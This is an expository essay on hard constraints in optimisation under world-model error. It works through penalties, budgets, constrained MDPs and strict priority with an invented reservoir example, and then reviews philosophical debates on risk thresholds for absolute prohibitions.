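# Hard limits on optimising systems whose world model may be wrong

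## Objectives, hard limits and wrong models

Constrained optimisation is the mathematics of choosing the best action that stays within stated limits. Boyd and Vandenberghe's *Convex Optimization* lists examples of actions that can be chosen this way, including the trades in an investment portfolio, the deflections of an aircraft's control surfaces and the allocation of resources. In each case a person describes what they want, and an algorithm picks the action. An optimising system is any program, machine or organisation that works like this.

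The description has to cover how the world will respond to the action, and that part may be wrong. Often the error only reduces profit. It is more serious when it concerns a limit that must not be exceeded, such as the height of a dam or the dose at which a drug becomes toxic.

### The basic problem

Write x for the action. The objective, f(x), is the quantity that the system tries to make as large as possible. A hard limit, or hard constraint, is a condition that no gain in the objective may buy off. By convention one writes it with a function g, arranged so that g(x) ≤ 0 exactly when the limit holds. (Textbooks often minimise a cost instead. Minimising −f is the same thing as maximising f.)

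The diet problem, an example from Boyd and Vandenberghe, is to find the cheapest combination of foods that supplies at least a required amount of every nutrient. Cost is the objective, and each nutrient requirement is a hard limit. A diet that halves the cost but supplies one per cent less iron than required is ruled out, just as a diet with no iron would be. Actions that satisfy every limit are feasible, and together they form the feasible set. One drawback of hard limits is that this set can be empty, in which case the problem is infeasible and has no solution, not even a least bad one.

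The diet problem already contains a model. The calculation relies on a table of how much of each nutrient a unit of each food supplies, and if the table overstates the iron in spinach, a diet that is feasible on paper leaves the eater short. Writing m for the model makes the dependence visible:

maximise f(x) subject to g(x, m) ≤ 0.

The feasible set is F(m), the set of actions that pass the test on model m. The process that actually operates in the world is m\*. People care about the limit g(x, m\*) ≤ 0, which the system cannot evaluate directly. A breach occurs when this limit fails in the real world, whatever the model predicted. The dangerous actions are in F(m) but not in F(m\*). Mistakenly ruling out a safe action loses some of the objective but does not cause a breach.

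Only some limits expose the system to this problem. A limit can restrict an action or its outcome. "Never fill the tank above the red line" restricts the action, and a gauge shows whether the system has obeyed. "Never flood the town" restricts the outcome, so the system needs a model to predict beforehand which actions would break the limit.

### What counts as a world model

A world model is a system's description of how its environment responds to actions. In *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, Zhu (2026) complains that people who build AI systems use the term loosely, applying it to equations of motion, learned simulators and video generators alike. Zhu settles on a broad definition: a learned representation of some aspects of an environment's structure, state or dynamics that supports understanding, prediction or decision-making. Mathematically, a world model is usually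 a probability distribution over the environment's next state, given its present state and the action. It can be incomplete and still serve its purpose, as when a model of the atmosphere leaves out nearly all of the world without making weather forecasts worse.

What a world model must capture depends on the limit. In their position paper *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) argue for AI systems with mathematical safety guarantees. They require the world model to be detailed enough to express the limit, which they call a safety specification when it is written in formal language. They distinguish a specification from a reward function, the score that many learning systems try to increase, partly because a system must be able to satisfy a specification completely. Once it has done so, the system has nothing further to pursue, as it always would with an open-ended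 score.

A system may have a wrong world model even if nobody wrote one down. *General agents contain world models* (2025) offers a proof that any agent that performs close enough to optimally across a sufficiently varied set of simple goals must have learned an accurate predictive model of its environment. The proof comes with an algorithm for extracting that model from the agent's policy, the rule it uses to select actions. The result concerns agents that do well at many goals, so it probably does not apply to a thermostat. For the agents it does cover, m exists, may be wrong in the usual ways, and is harder to inspect than a model someone wrote down.

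A proof that a plan keeps its limit applies only to the model. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge this and give a simple calculation. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, and a proof shows that the limit holds on the model for n steps, then the limit holds in the real world with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With ε at one in a thousand and n at one thousand, this lower bound is about 37 per cent. Somebody also has to justify the value of ε. Some object that the world is too complex to model well enough. Dalrymple and colleagues reply, among other things, that every safety strategy rests on beliefs about the world that could be false, and that a world model makes them explicit. That seems right, and making these beliefs explicit lets people check them, though they can still be just as false.

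The model on which the system actually computed its plan is the nominal model.

### A reservoir with two possible floods

An invented example, with numbers chosen for easy arithmetic, will show where the errors enter. A reservoir operator chooses a stored water level x of at most 100 m, the height of the dam. Revenue rises by 1 for every metre stored, so f(x) = x. Then a flood arrives and adds a surge of S metres. The hard limit is that the water must not overflow:

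x + S ≤ 100.

The operator has two models of the surge, S. Under model A, S follows a normal distribution (the bell curve) with mean 10 and standard deviation 2. Under model B, snowmelt and rain arrive together, and S is normal with mean 18 and standard deviation 2. A and B are rival models, meaning structurally different models of the same system that the evidence so far has not ruled out.

The numbers in this example are invented, but real flood estimates face the same difficulty. According to the US Geological Survey (USGS), in *Interagency Flood-Typing and Mixed Population Studies*, US federal guidelines for estimating flood frequency generally assume that similar processes produce the largest flood of each year. Snowmelt, rainfall, rain falling on snow and hurricanes can each produce floods, and ignoring the differences between them can make risk estimates inaccurate. Colorado State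 University's *Study shows need to revise existing methods for estimating flood risk* reports that a team led by Guo Yu examined historical floods in 308 watersheds in the western United States and found that 64 per cent of them frequently had two or three types of flood. Floods driven by rain, including rain on snow, tended to be substantially larger than snowmelt floods. Conventional methods, which pool the types, tended to underestimate flood frequency at more than half of the sites, which for a dam operator is a more dangerous error than overestimating it.

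### Three kinds of doubt

The operator can be unsure of the surge in three ways.

Chance variation would remain even if A were exactly right and the operator knew it. One flood raises the water by 8 m and the next by 13 m. About two floods in three raise it by 8 to 12 m, but however much the operator studies, they cannot predict how far the next flood will raise the water.

Parameter values may also be unknown. The operator has to estimate the figure of 10 from records. Twenty-five recorded floods, with a standard deviation of 2 m, give the mean to within about 0.8 m either way at 95 per cent confidence. More data of the same sort reliably reduces this uncertainty. A hundred floods would give the mean to within about 0.4 m.

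Structural uncertainty is doubt about the form of the model, meaning which mechanisms exist. Model A includes rain but not snow. Suppose all the records come from years when the snow had gone before the rains began. With a century of such records, the operator would get an increasingly exact estimate near 10, with an error band that never comes close to 18. The band measures doubt about a number within A's form and doesn't account for mechanisms that A leaves out. A narrow band can therefore mislead an operator who reads it as a measure of everything that might go wrong.

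Other fields classify uncertainty differently. Hansen and Sargent, in *Risk, Ambiguity, and Misspecification*, distinguish risks (unknown outcomes with known probabilities), ambiguities (unknown weights on alternative probability models) and misspecifications (unknown ways in which a model gives flawed probabilities). In these terms, chance variation is risk, and doubt about a parameter is a form of ambiguity. Structural uncertainty can be either of the other two. It is ambiguity while the operator is considering both A and B, and misspecification if the true mechanism is one that nobody has considered. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) separates randomness within a risk model from doubt about the model, which it divides into parameter, model and completeness uncertainty. Completeness uncertainty is doubt about what the analysis has left out. A later revision of the NRC guidance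 includes a programme of monitoring, feedback and corrective action among the remedies for it, which implies that calculation alone is not enough. *A view on model misspecification in uncertainty quantification* (2022) finds similarly inconsistent terminology in machine learning, where some authors count misspecification as part of a wider category of doubt about the model, some name it separately, and some ignore it.

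People seem to treat these kinds of doubt differently when money is at stake. In *Three Layers of Uncertainty*, Aydogan, Berger and colleagues offered 125 students at Bocconi University bets that paid €20 or nothing on the colour of a card drawn from a deck. One deck held equal proportions of black and red. In a second, the share of black cards took one of two stated values, for example 25 or 75 per cent, each with a known chance of one half. A third kept the same two values but with unknown chances. A fourth was likely to have one of the two values but might have some other, unspecified composition. On average the students gave up 8.4 per cent of their expected payoff to avoid not knowing the chances of the two listed compositions, and a further 5.3 per cent to avoid the possibility that neither was correct. Follow-up experiments with risk professionals and online subjects supported the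 distinction. The results don't prove that the students were right to pay, but they are evidence that people other than theorists can distinguish doubt about which listed model is correct from doubt about whether any of them is.

### What "misspecified" means

A model, or a set of models M, is misspecified when it does not contain the true process m\* for any values of its parameters. Misspecification depends on both the set and the world, and enlarging the set can fix it. If B is true, {A} is misspecified but {A, B} is not. If the real danger is a landslide into the reservoir, which neither A nor B includes, {A, B} is misspecified too.

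A and B are bell curves of the same width with different means, so a family of bell curves with every possible mean contains B's distribution and does not meet the definition of misspecification under B. But an operator who fits that family to records of rain alone still gets a mean near 10. Including the true distribution in the family is of little use if the data give no evidence for it. A family that allowed only means within 0.8 m of 10, as the 25 recorded floods suggest, would meet the definition under B.

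Under a strict reading of the definition, every model is wrong. Cerreia-Vioglio, Hansen and colleagues (2025), in *Making Decisions under Model Misspecification*, start from the view that every model is a deliberate simplification and hence misspecified. They object to the assumption, common in decision theory since Abraham Wald's work of 1950, that the correct model is among those the decision maker has put forward. They also quote the statistician George Box, who accepted that all models are wrong but advised worrying about the serious errors: "It is inappropriate to be concerned about mice when there are tigers abroad." For a hard limit, serious errors can be defined fairly exactly as those that let an unsafe action into the feasible set. If A is slightly wrong about how often surges of 3 m occur, no plan near the top of the dam is affected, but the missing snowmelt matters because it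 changes which levels are safe.

*Distributionally robust portfolio maximisation and marginal utility pricing* (2021) acknowledges that the line between ambiguity and misspecification may look artificial, and draws it roughly where the models stop belonging to a specific, often parametric, family. Formenti (2026), in *Self-Confirming Equilibrium under Model Misspecification*, bases the distinction on what a decision maker expects from further evidence. Someone who faces only ambiguity expects that enough information of the right kind would single out one model on the list, while someone who fears misspecification does not count on that, however much information arrives. Formenti's distinction is useful because it affects what the operator should do next. Waiting for more floods may decide between A and B, but it is a poor defence against a mechanism that nobody has thought of. Economists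 have built formal decision criteria for misspecification, the harder case.

### Planning on the average surge

Suppose the operator adopts A as the nominal model and makes the simplest plan, replacing the random surge with its average. The limit becomes x + 10 ≤ 100. Revenue rises with every metre, so the best plan is at the limit, x = 90.

The water overflows whenever S exceeds 10 m. Under A, this happens in half of all floods, because S follows a bell curve with a mean of 10 m. Under B, the mean is 18 m, four standard deviations above 10 m, so the water overflows in about 99.997 per cent of floods.

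The overflow under A happens even though the model is perfect, because the operator set the limit on the average flood and the town downstream has to live with the actual one. The near-certain overflow under B happens because the model is wrong, and the operator could not have learned about the snow by stating the limit more carefully for A alone. The operator therefore has to decide how to state the limit when the surge is random and how to keep it when m is wrong.

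## Writing a limit beside an objective: penalties, budgets and strict priority

The operator can build the limit on overflow into the calculation by subtracting a penalty for the risk of overflow from revenue, capping the average amount of overflow, or putting safety first and using revenue only to choose between equally safe plans. These methods lead to different water levels.

### Penalties

A penalty subtracts a charge for risk from the objective:

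maximise f(x) − λ p(x, m).

Here p(x, m) is the probability of a breach at level x, calculated with model m, and λ is a positive number that sets the penalty when a breach is certain. With λ at 50, a 10 per cent risk of overflow lowers the score as much as losing 5 m of stored water. The optimiser then has a single score and no limit, so it raises the water for as long as another centimetre adds more revenue than penalty.

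Lagrange's method of multipliers offers a way to choose λ. Suppose the operator decides to accept an overflow in 1 per cent of floods. (Whether a limit that allows this still counts as hard is a separate question.) Under model A, where the surge has a mean of 10 m and a standard deviation of 2 m, the highest level that qualifies is 85.35 m, because 1 per cent of surges exceed 14.65 m. The method folds the limit into the objective,

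L(x, λ) = f(x) − λ (p(x, m) − 0.01),

and looks for the λ at which maximising L, with no limit at all, leads back to 85.35 m. The slope of L is zero at its maximum, so f′(x) = λ p′(x), which gives λ = f′(x) / p′(x). Revenue rises by 1 per metre. At 85.35 m the breach probability rises by about 0.0133 per metre, which is the height of A's bell curve at a surge of 14.65 m. So λ is 1/0.0133, or about 75.

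Economists call this multiplier a shadow price because it measures how much the objective would improve if the limit were slightly looser. Accepting a risk of 1.1 per cent instead of 1 per cent would let the operator store about 7 cm more water, close to the multiplier's estimate of 7.5 cm (75 × 0.001 = 0.075 m).

The slope p′(x) comes from the model, so λ depends on the model too. Suppose the operator learns that the standard deviation of the surge is really 4 m, updates the model and optimises again, but keeps λ at 75. The new plan is 82.0 m, and it overflows in about 2.2 per cent of floods. To get back to 1 per cent, the operator would have to double λ to 150. The operator had the right model but still exceeded the accepted risk, because they had tuned λ on the earlier one.

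Planning on the wrong model does much more damage. If snowmelt arrives with the rain, as in model B, holding the level at 85.35 m leads to overflow in about 95 per cent of floods. Under B the operator would have to stay at 77.35 m to keep the risk at 1 per cent. A heavier penalty could push them that low while they still plan on A, but λ would have to be about 2.5 billion. This is because the penalty multiplies the risk calculated from the model, and under A the chance of overflow at 77.35 m is roughly one in eight billion.

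The penalty has another weakness, which would remain even if the model were correct. A probability cannot exceed 1, so the penalty cannot exceed λ. Suppose the price of water rises tenfold, so that each metre earns 10, while λ stays at 75. The best cautious plan is now about 88.2 m, with an 18 per cent risk of overflow and a score of about 868. Filling the reservoir to the brim makes an overflow practically certain, but it scores 925 (1,000 less the penalty of 75), so the operator fills it. A hard limit must hold however large the gain from breaking it, but with any finite λ, a large enough gain outweighs the penalty. *Multi-Objective Policy Gradients with Topological Constraints* (2022) makes the same point about learning systems, where the penalty may not rule out actions that break the limit unless the multiplier is large enough.

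*Cancellation-Free Constrained SquareCB for Safe Controller Selection* (2026) bounds how large the multiplier needs to be when the objective and the cost both lie between 0 and 1. If some available policy keeps the limit with an amount δ to spare, a suitable multiplier λ exists and is at most 1/δ. Switching from the best permitted policy to this safer one loses at most 1 in the objective and saves at least λδ in penalties, so if λδ were more than 1, the safer policy would score higher than the supposed best, a contradiction. The bound is 10 when δ is 0.1 and 1,000 when δ is 0.001. It doesn't apply to an absolute ban on breaches, because no policy has a breach probability below zero and so none has anything to spare. In the reservoir example, the multiplier grows without end as the permitted risk shrinks. Under A it is about 5,000 for one overflow in ten thousand floods and about 400,000 for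 one in a million.

### Budgets on average cost

With a budget, the operator states how much overflow they will accept and does not have to put a price on a breach. The accepted amount does not change when the price of water rises.

The standard formulation for a series of decisions is the constrained Markov decision process, of which *SHAPO* (2026) gives a compact definition. The process has states s, such as the water level and the depth of snow on the hills, and actions a, such as how much water to release. A transition rule gives the probability of each next state, and a starting distribution gives the probability of each first state. Every step brings a reward r(s, a) and a cost c(s, a) of zero or more. A policy π selects the actions, and the problem is to

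maximise E[Σ γᵗ r(sₜ, aₜ)] subject to E[Σ γᵗ c(sₜ, aₜ)] ≤ d.

E is the average over all possible outcomes, γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1 that gives later steps less weight, and d is the cap. If the cost is 1 whenever the dam overflows and 0 otherwise, d caps the expected number of overflows, with later ones counting for less.

Because the cap applies to an average, single runs can exceed it. If the cap is one expected overflow per hundred seasons, with no discounting, a policy can meet it by keeping the reservoir nearly empty for ninety-nine seasons and filling it to the brim in the hundredth, which floods the town on a date known in advance. This probably isn't the most profitable policy that meets the cap.

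A limit on an average can also make it best to act at random. Csaba Szepesvári gives a small example in a blog post, *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020). There are two states, left and right, and only the first step counts. The system is scored on an objective and on a second quantity whose average must not fall below 0. In the left state it can stay, which scores 0 on both, or move right, which scores +1 on the objective and −1 on the second quantity. If it starts on the right, it stays there and scores +1 on both. If the system starts on the left three times in four and always moves right, the second quantity averages −0.5, which breaks the limit. If it never moves, it keeps within the limit but averages only 0.25 on the objective. The best policy is to move right from the left state with probability one third, which brings the second quantity's average to exactly 0 and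 raises the objective's average to 0.5. Szepesvári says it is hard to get people to accept randomising in many applications, because nobody can easily explain or answer for a random choice.

The best policy also depends on the starting distribution. The system can always move right if it starts on the left no more than half the time, but it must never move if it always starts there. In an ordinary decision process, which has no cap, one policy is best from every starting state.

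Tercan and Ozay (2025), in *Initial Distribution Sensitivity of Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, measured this sensitivity on a simulated pendulum pivoting at the surface of a body of water. The task was to hold the pendulum upright, with one budget for time under water and another for motor effort. They computed the best policy for each of three starting distributions: mostly upright, mostly hanging straight down, and uniform. They then tested each policy on 100 other starting distributions drawn at random, counting how often it stayed within both budgets and came within 0.01 of the best attainable reward. The policy for upright starts did so in 33 per cent of cases, the policy for hanging starts in 1 per cent and the policy for uniform starts in 51 per cent.

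The policy for upright starts generally failed by exceeding the effort budget. A pendulum that starts upright needs little force and seldom reaches a position that needs more, so the policy could prescribe very large forces in those other positions with almost no effect on average effort. When the pendulum started in those positions, the policy used large forces routinely. The policies for the other two starting distributions used less force and stayed within budget from more starting positions, but earned somewhat less reward. Tercan and Ozay point out that a policy could instead depend on its actual starting state, but this would require solving a separate problem for every starting state, and large systems have too many. An error about where the system usually starts is therefore another world-model error that can break a hard limit, even if the model's transition rule is perfect.

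A limit that must hold at every step is stricter than a cap on the average. It requires c(sₜ, aₜ) ≤ d at each step of every run, so a quiet season cannot make up for a flooded one. If costs are never negative, an average cap of zero amounts to a per-step limit of zero, because numbers of zero or more average zero only if practically all of them are zero. But a per-step limit may be impossible to keep. A bell curve has no upper end, so under model A even an empty reservoir has some minute chance of overflowing. The operator has to assume a largest possible surge or accept a limit that holds only with a certain probability.

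Many systems learn the policy and the multiplier λ together. *Reward Constrained Policy Optimization* (2018) describes a version where the policy adapts quickly to the current penalty while λ rises slowly until the policy stays within the limit. In *Effective Reward Specification in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024), λ also falls whenever the policy is within the limit. Designers then don't have to derive λ from a model, but its value depends on how well the policy keeps to the limit in the training environment, which is often a simulator.

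The policy can break the limit while λ is still adjusting, which *Constrained Markov Decision Processes via Backward Value Functions* (2020) lists among the approach's main problems. Szepesvári also thinks most papers are wrong to adjust λ more slowly than the policy. He simulated a problem with one state and two actions in which the best policy takes each action half the time. With λ changing slowly, the policy kept swinging between always taking one action and always taking the other. It settled when λ changed quickly and the policy slowly, although he says he has not seen a complete analysis of that arrangement either.

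### Strict priority

Under strict priority, also called lexicographic priority, the operator ranks plans by breach probability and compares revenue only between plans with equal breach probabilities. A dictionary orders words in the same way, using the second letter only when the first letters match. No amount of revenue can then justify any extra risk of a breach, which seems to be exactly what the definition of a hard limit requires.

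Strict priority also empties the reservoir. Under model A every centimetre of stored water adds something to the probability of overflow, so no two levels tie and the operator never compares revenue. At 50 m the breach probability is already below one in 10⁸⁸, yet 49 m ranks higher, and 0 m ranks highest. These minute differences come from the far tail of a bell curve fitted to ordinary floods, so the ranking depends entirely on the part of the model with the least evidence.

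The obvious repair is to stop comparing risks once they are small enough. Skalse and Abate, in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, define an ordering that ranks plans by safety if they fall short of a safety threshold and by the objective if they reach it. With the threshold at a 1 per cent risk, this again gives 85.35 m under A. One advantage over an ordinary constraint is that the ordering still picks out the safest plan when none reaches the threshold, whereas a constrained problem would have no solution.

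Most optimisation methods need a single number for each plan, higher for better plans, but under pure strict priority no such number exists in general. Suppose one did, and call it u. For each breach probability p between 0 and 1, take two plans that share it, one earning 0 and the other earning 1. The second plan is better, so there is a gap between their values of u. Any plan with a lower p beats any plan with a higher one, so the gaps for different values of p cannot overlap. Each gap contains at least one fraction (a ratio of whole numbers), so we can match each p with a different fraction. But there are more numbers between 0 and 1 than there are fractions, so u cannot exist.

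The argument holds only if risk varies continuously. For a finite list of plans, a single score can represent strict priority if it penalises risk with a very large λ. This λ has to exceed the range of revenue divided by the smallest nonzero difference in risk. If revenue spans 100 and risks differ by at least one in a million, λ has to be above 100 million. Optimising twice avoids the need for such a large λ. The first step finds the lowest attainable risk, and the second maximises revenue among the plans that attain it.

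### Can a single reward express a limit?

Reinforcement learning trains a system by giving it a numerical reward after each step. Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis is that we can think of every goal as maximising expected total reward. If that is right, a designer only has to find the right reward and never needs a separate hard limit. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021) showed that some tasks cannot be expressed by any Markov reward function, the usual kind, in which the reward depends only on the latest step.

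Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, then worked out exactly what the hypothesis assumes. They describe a goal as a set of preferences between possible histories, including lotteries over histories, and prove that a Markov reward can represent the goal if and only if the preferences satisfy five axioms. Four are the classical axioms of expected utility. Completeness means that for every pair of options, either one is better or the two are equally good. Transitivity means that preferences never run in a circle. Independence means that mixing two options with the same third option, in the same proportions, does not change which is better. Continuity means that if A is better than B and B is better than C, some lottery between A and C is exactly as good as B. The fifth axiom governs how preferences between two futures carry over when the same step is added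 before both.

A budget on average risk violates independence, as Bowling and colleagues show with a two-action example. The reservoir gives a similar example. Under A, a level of 84.8 m overflows in about 0.5 per cent of floods and a level of 85.7 m in about 1.6 per cent, so an operator with a cap of 1 per cent must prefer 84.8 m. Suppose the operator instead tosses a coin, using one of these two levels on heads and 80 m, where overflow is almost impossible, on tails. The average risk is then about 0.2 per cent with the lower level and 0.8 per cent with the higher. Both are within the cap, so the operator now prefers 85.7 m, which earns more. This reversal violates independence because tails brings the same result in both lotteries and so should not affect the preference.

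This can count against the reward hypothesis or against budgets. People in the town would take little comfort from knowing that the coin might have landed the other way, and a rule that forbids something outright but permits it by lottery looks like a poor version of "never". Strict priority doesn't have this fault. It satisfies independence and violates continuity. If C is a certain flood, any lottery that includes C is worse than every plan with no risk of flooding, however little that plan earns, so there is no break-even point. Bowling and colleagues note that Melvin Hausner dropped continuity as early as 1953 to allow for values with several dimensions. According to *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning (2024)*, a designer who accepts the hypothesis can encode only goals whose values are all comparable and share a common scale, whereas somebody who sets a hard limit is refusing to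 put it on the same scale as the objective.

The usual reply, that a multiplier turns the constrained problem into an ordinary one, holds only if the multiplier λ remains free to respond to the policy. *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls the version with a multiplier an "equivalent unconstrained problem", but the equivalence fails if the designer fixes λ at its best value and gives the system the combined reward. In Szepesvári's example with the left and right states, the best multiplier is 1, so moving right earns 1 − 1 = 0, the same as staying. A system that maximises the combined reward then has no reason to choose the correct policy, moving one time in three, over always moving right, which breaks the limit. A slightly smaller λ makes it always move and a slightly larger one makes it never move, so no fixed λ singles out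 the correct policy.

Szepesvári compares this to rock-paper-scissors. Against an opponent who plays at random, every strategy does equally well on average, but only random play leaves a thinking opponent nothing to exploit. Zahavy, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2021) likewise find in *Reward is enough for convex MDPs* that an unchanging reward cannot express a class of problems that includes constrained ones, and they reformulate the problem to get round this. Even with a free multiplier, the penalised and constrained problems can have different best values when the cap must hold under the worst of several models, as Ma, Chen and colleagues (2025) show in *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality*.

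Part of the disagreement is about what it means to express a goal. Skalse and Abate observe that it is easy to find a reward that makes the desired policy the best one, at least if that policy doesn't randomise or depend on the past. They require the reward to rank all policies correctly, because learning systems in complex environments rarely find the best policy. By this standard, a single Markov reward works only if the goal is a weighted sum of the separate rewards. Apart from trivial cases, such a reward cannot express strict priority or a threshold.

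The stricter standard seems right for a hard limit. In the reservoir, the penalty with λ at 75 makes 85.35 m the best plan under A. But 86 m, which overflows in 2.3 per cent of floods, scores 84.3, while 84 m, which overflows in about 0.1 per cent, scores 83.9. An optimiser that had found just these two plans would choose 86 m, even though only 84 m keeps within the accepted risk of 1 per cent.

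## What "never" can mean when every action carries risk

Nearly every action has some chance of breaking nearly any limit, which is why strict priority emptied the reservoir. Whoever sets a hard limit therefore has to decide how likely a breach must be before the limit rules out an action. Moral philosophers have argued about this for absolute prohibitions, such as a ban on punishing the innocent. Engineers usually write a maximum probability of breach into the calculation and run into many of the same difficulties.

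### From "any risk" to a threshold

Huemer (2010), in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, considers an act that has some probability p of being of a forbidden kind. If any p above zero rules the act out, nearly everything becomes wrong. Someone who must never break a promise cannot go for a walk, because the walk might break a promise they have forgotten. If only p = 1 rules the act out, the ban has almost no effect, because almost nothing is certain. For example, under model A, where the surge averages 10 m with a standard deviation of 2 m, the ban would still allow filling the reservoir to 99 m, because this causes an overflow in 99.9997 per cent of floods rather than all of them.

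If "never" is written into a formula in the obvious way, as an infinite penalty for a breach, then any action that might cause a breach has an infinite expected penalty, however small the risk. *How to Model Lexical Priority* (Smith, 2025) gives the example of a doctor with three drugs for a disease that kills anyone who goes untreated. All three cure it, but each can trigger a fatal reaction, with probabilities of 20 per cent, 1 per cent and one in 100 million. The expected penalty is infinite for all of them, so the calculation lets the doctor give any of the three, which is known as the problem of permissiveness.

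Strict priority solves the doctor's problem, because the doctor compares the risks of death first and picks the third drug. But it doesn't solve the problem of risk. Suppose a friend has a headache, and a short drive to buy painkillers has a one in 100 million chance of killing somebody. Strict priority forbids the drive, even if it would cure a billion headaches.

A threshold would allow the drive, because it allows any act whose probability of breaching the limit is below some number t. But it raises the third problem, agglomeration. Suppose t is 5 per cent and two independent acts each carry a 3 per cent risk. Each is allowed on its own. The chance that both keep the limit is 0.97 × 0.97, or 94.1 per cent, so together they carry a 5.9 per cent risk and exceed the threshold.

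The standard example comes from Smith and Jackson (2006), in *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty*, and is retold in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty*. Two skiers are coming down a mountain by different paths, and each will set off an avalanche that kills ten people unless you shoot that skier. You may kill a deliberate attacker, but you must never kill an innocent skier, meaning one who doesn't know they are endangering others. Suppose "never" means that the probability of killing an innocent skier must not exceed 5 per cent. If each skier is independently innocent with probability p, at least one is innocent with probability 2p − p². When p is 3 per cent, you may shoot either skier but not both, because the combined risk is 5.9 per cent. One could judge each shot separately, but then a marksman able to hit both skiers with one bullet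 would be allowed to kill them with two bullets and forbidden to do it with one, which is hard to believe.

Huemer turns the example into a principle. If it is right to do A whether or not you do B, and right to do B whether or not you do A, it should be right to do both. The "whether or not" condition excludes cases like a bomb that you defuse by cutting either of two wires but set off by cutting both. It doesn't exclude the skiers, because shooting one has no effect on whether the other is innocent.

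An absolutist could reply that risks accumulate, so the first shot uses up most of the risk the threshold allows and makes the second shot wrong. Huemer tests this reply on criminal trials. Even if courts convicted only when the probability of innocence was below 0.005 per cent, a thousandth of the threshold, a million convictions at about that level would still punish about 50 innocent people. The accumulated risk of punishing at least one would be practically 100 per cent, so the courts would have to close. Counting only each juror's own past decisions is no better, since one jury might need to be 95 per cent sure of guilt while another needs 99 per cent because its members had earlier convicted somebody with a 4 per cent chance of innocence.

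Some absolutists try to restrict the ban to something the agent can check directly, such as their own intentions, rather than the outcome. The doctrine of double effect says one must never intend to harm the innocent, but it sometimes permits harm that is foreseen and not intended. A pilot who bombs a military target may not know whether civilians will die, but can perhaps be sure of not intending to kill them. Huemer answers that the ban still depends on whether the person the agent aims at is innocent, which is a fact outside the agent's head. Anyone aiming at a person who is probably guilty therefore has to choose between the same three positions as before.

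### Counting the risk to each person

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Ron Aboodi, Adi Borer and David Enoch apply the threshold to the risk that an act imposes on each individual, not to the risk that it wrongs somebody or other. On this view, you may shoot both skiers, with one bullet or two, because neither faces more than a 3 per cent risk of dying while innocent. The courts can also stay open, because a system that is nearly certain to punish some innocent people each year may still impose only a small risk on any given person.

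In Huemer's counterexample, the threshold is 10 per cent and a soldier has three ways to end a just war, each of which would save many times more lives than it took. He can shoot the enemy leader's brother, who has a 10.1 per cent chance of being an innocent non-combatant. He can bomb a building that holds 500 people, with a 10 per cent chance that all of them are innocent. Or he can have a computer pick one of ten cities at random, each with a million innocent inhabitants, and destroy it. The rule forbids the first option, because the chance that the brother is innocent is above 10 per cent. It permits the third, which is certain to kill a million innocent people, because no individual's risk of being killed is above 10 per cent.

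Huemer notes that the reply also fails when the same person faces several risks. He adds that such cases may be rarer and less troubling, but a dam is one of them. The same households live below it every year, and an overflow that reaches one of them probably reaches most of the others. The risk to each household is therefore close to the total risk. If each of ten independent floods has a 1 per cent chance of causing an overflow, a household faces a 9.6 per cent chance of at least one.

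### Deriving the threshold from dominance

Another objection to thresholds is that they seem arbitrary, since it is hard to say why an act with a 4.9 per cent risk should pass and one with a 5.1 per cent risk should fail. In *Moral Uncertainty for Deontologists*, Tarsney tries to derive a threshold from stochastic dominance, a principle that is hard to reject. One option stochastically dominates another if it is at least as likely to reach any given level of value, and more likely to reach some level. Suppose one ticket pays $1 if a fair coin lands heads and another pays $2 if it lands tails. The second dominates the first, because both have a 50 per cent chance of paying at least $1 but only the second can pay $2.

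Now suppose you have tickets for a game this afternoon but vaguely remember promising to help a friend paint her house. The game is worth 20 to you and painting is worth 5, but keeping a promise is worth more than any such number and breaking one is worse than any. If there is a 50 per cent chance that you promised, painting and the game are equally likely to be worth at least 20. Only painting is certain to be worth at least 5, and only painting can be worth more than 20, so painting dominates and you must paint. If the chance that you promised is 49 per cent, the game has a 51 per cent chance of being worth at least 20 and painting has only 49 per cent, so neither option dominates. The threshold is therefore 50 per cent. It drops to 40 per cent if your team has a one in three chance of losing and a loss would make the game worth −10.

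A threshold of 50 per cent is far too lenient for a dam. Tarsney agrees that it also looks too lenient for a judge, who should not accept a 49 per cent chance that the defendant is innocent, and presents it as a minimum to which other principles might add. The threshold also depends on treating compliance as infinitely good. Suppose instead that complying is worth 5 in every case. The safe option then never reaches 20, while the risky one does so with probability 1 − p. The risky option is therefore dominated only when p is 1, which brings back the useless rule that an action is forbidden only if it is certain to break the limit. Tarsney notes that the infinite reward for complying is unnecessary if the agent is sufficiently uncertain about the background value of all the options, and that the threshold can then come arbitrarily close to zero. But operators would have to work out how uncertain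 they are about that background value before they knew the threshold.

Tarsney proposes to handle agglomeration by judging each choice by itself and permitting any series of permitted choices, whatever its total risk. Killing both skiers with one bullet counts as two choices if you could have shot either skier alone. If your only options are to shoot both or neither, you face a single choice with a risk of 5.9 per cent, and you must let twenty people die. Tarsney admits that this is very counterintuitive but argues that an absolutist has to accept something like it somewhere.

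The argument proceeds in small steps, starting with one agent who may run a 1 per cent risk of killing an innocent person to save ten others. If so, a thousand agents may each do this, and so may one agent a thousand times in her life. She may then do it a thousand times at once, by pressing a thousand buttons or a master button that has the same effect as pressing them all. Next, the separate buttons disappear, leaving only the master button. In the last steps, the risks are linked so that exactly ten innocent people will die, and she learns their names. She is then certain to kill ten named people to save 10,000, which absolutism forbids. Tarsney thinks the least implausible place to stop is where the separate buttons disappear.

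A rule that approves any action with a 1 per cent risk of a breach is unsatisfactory for a system that makes many decisions. Over a thousand independent choices, each with that risk, the probability of at least one breach is 99.996 per cent, even though the rule would have approved every choice.

### Comparing the available acts

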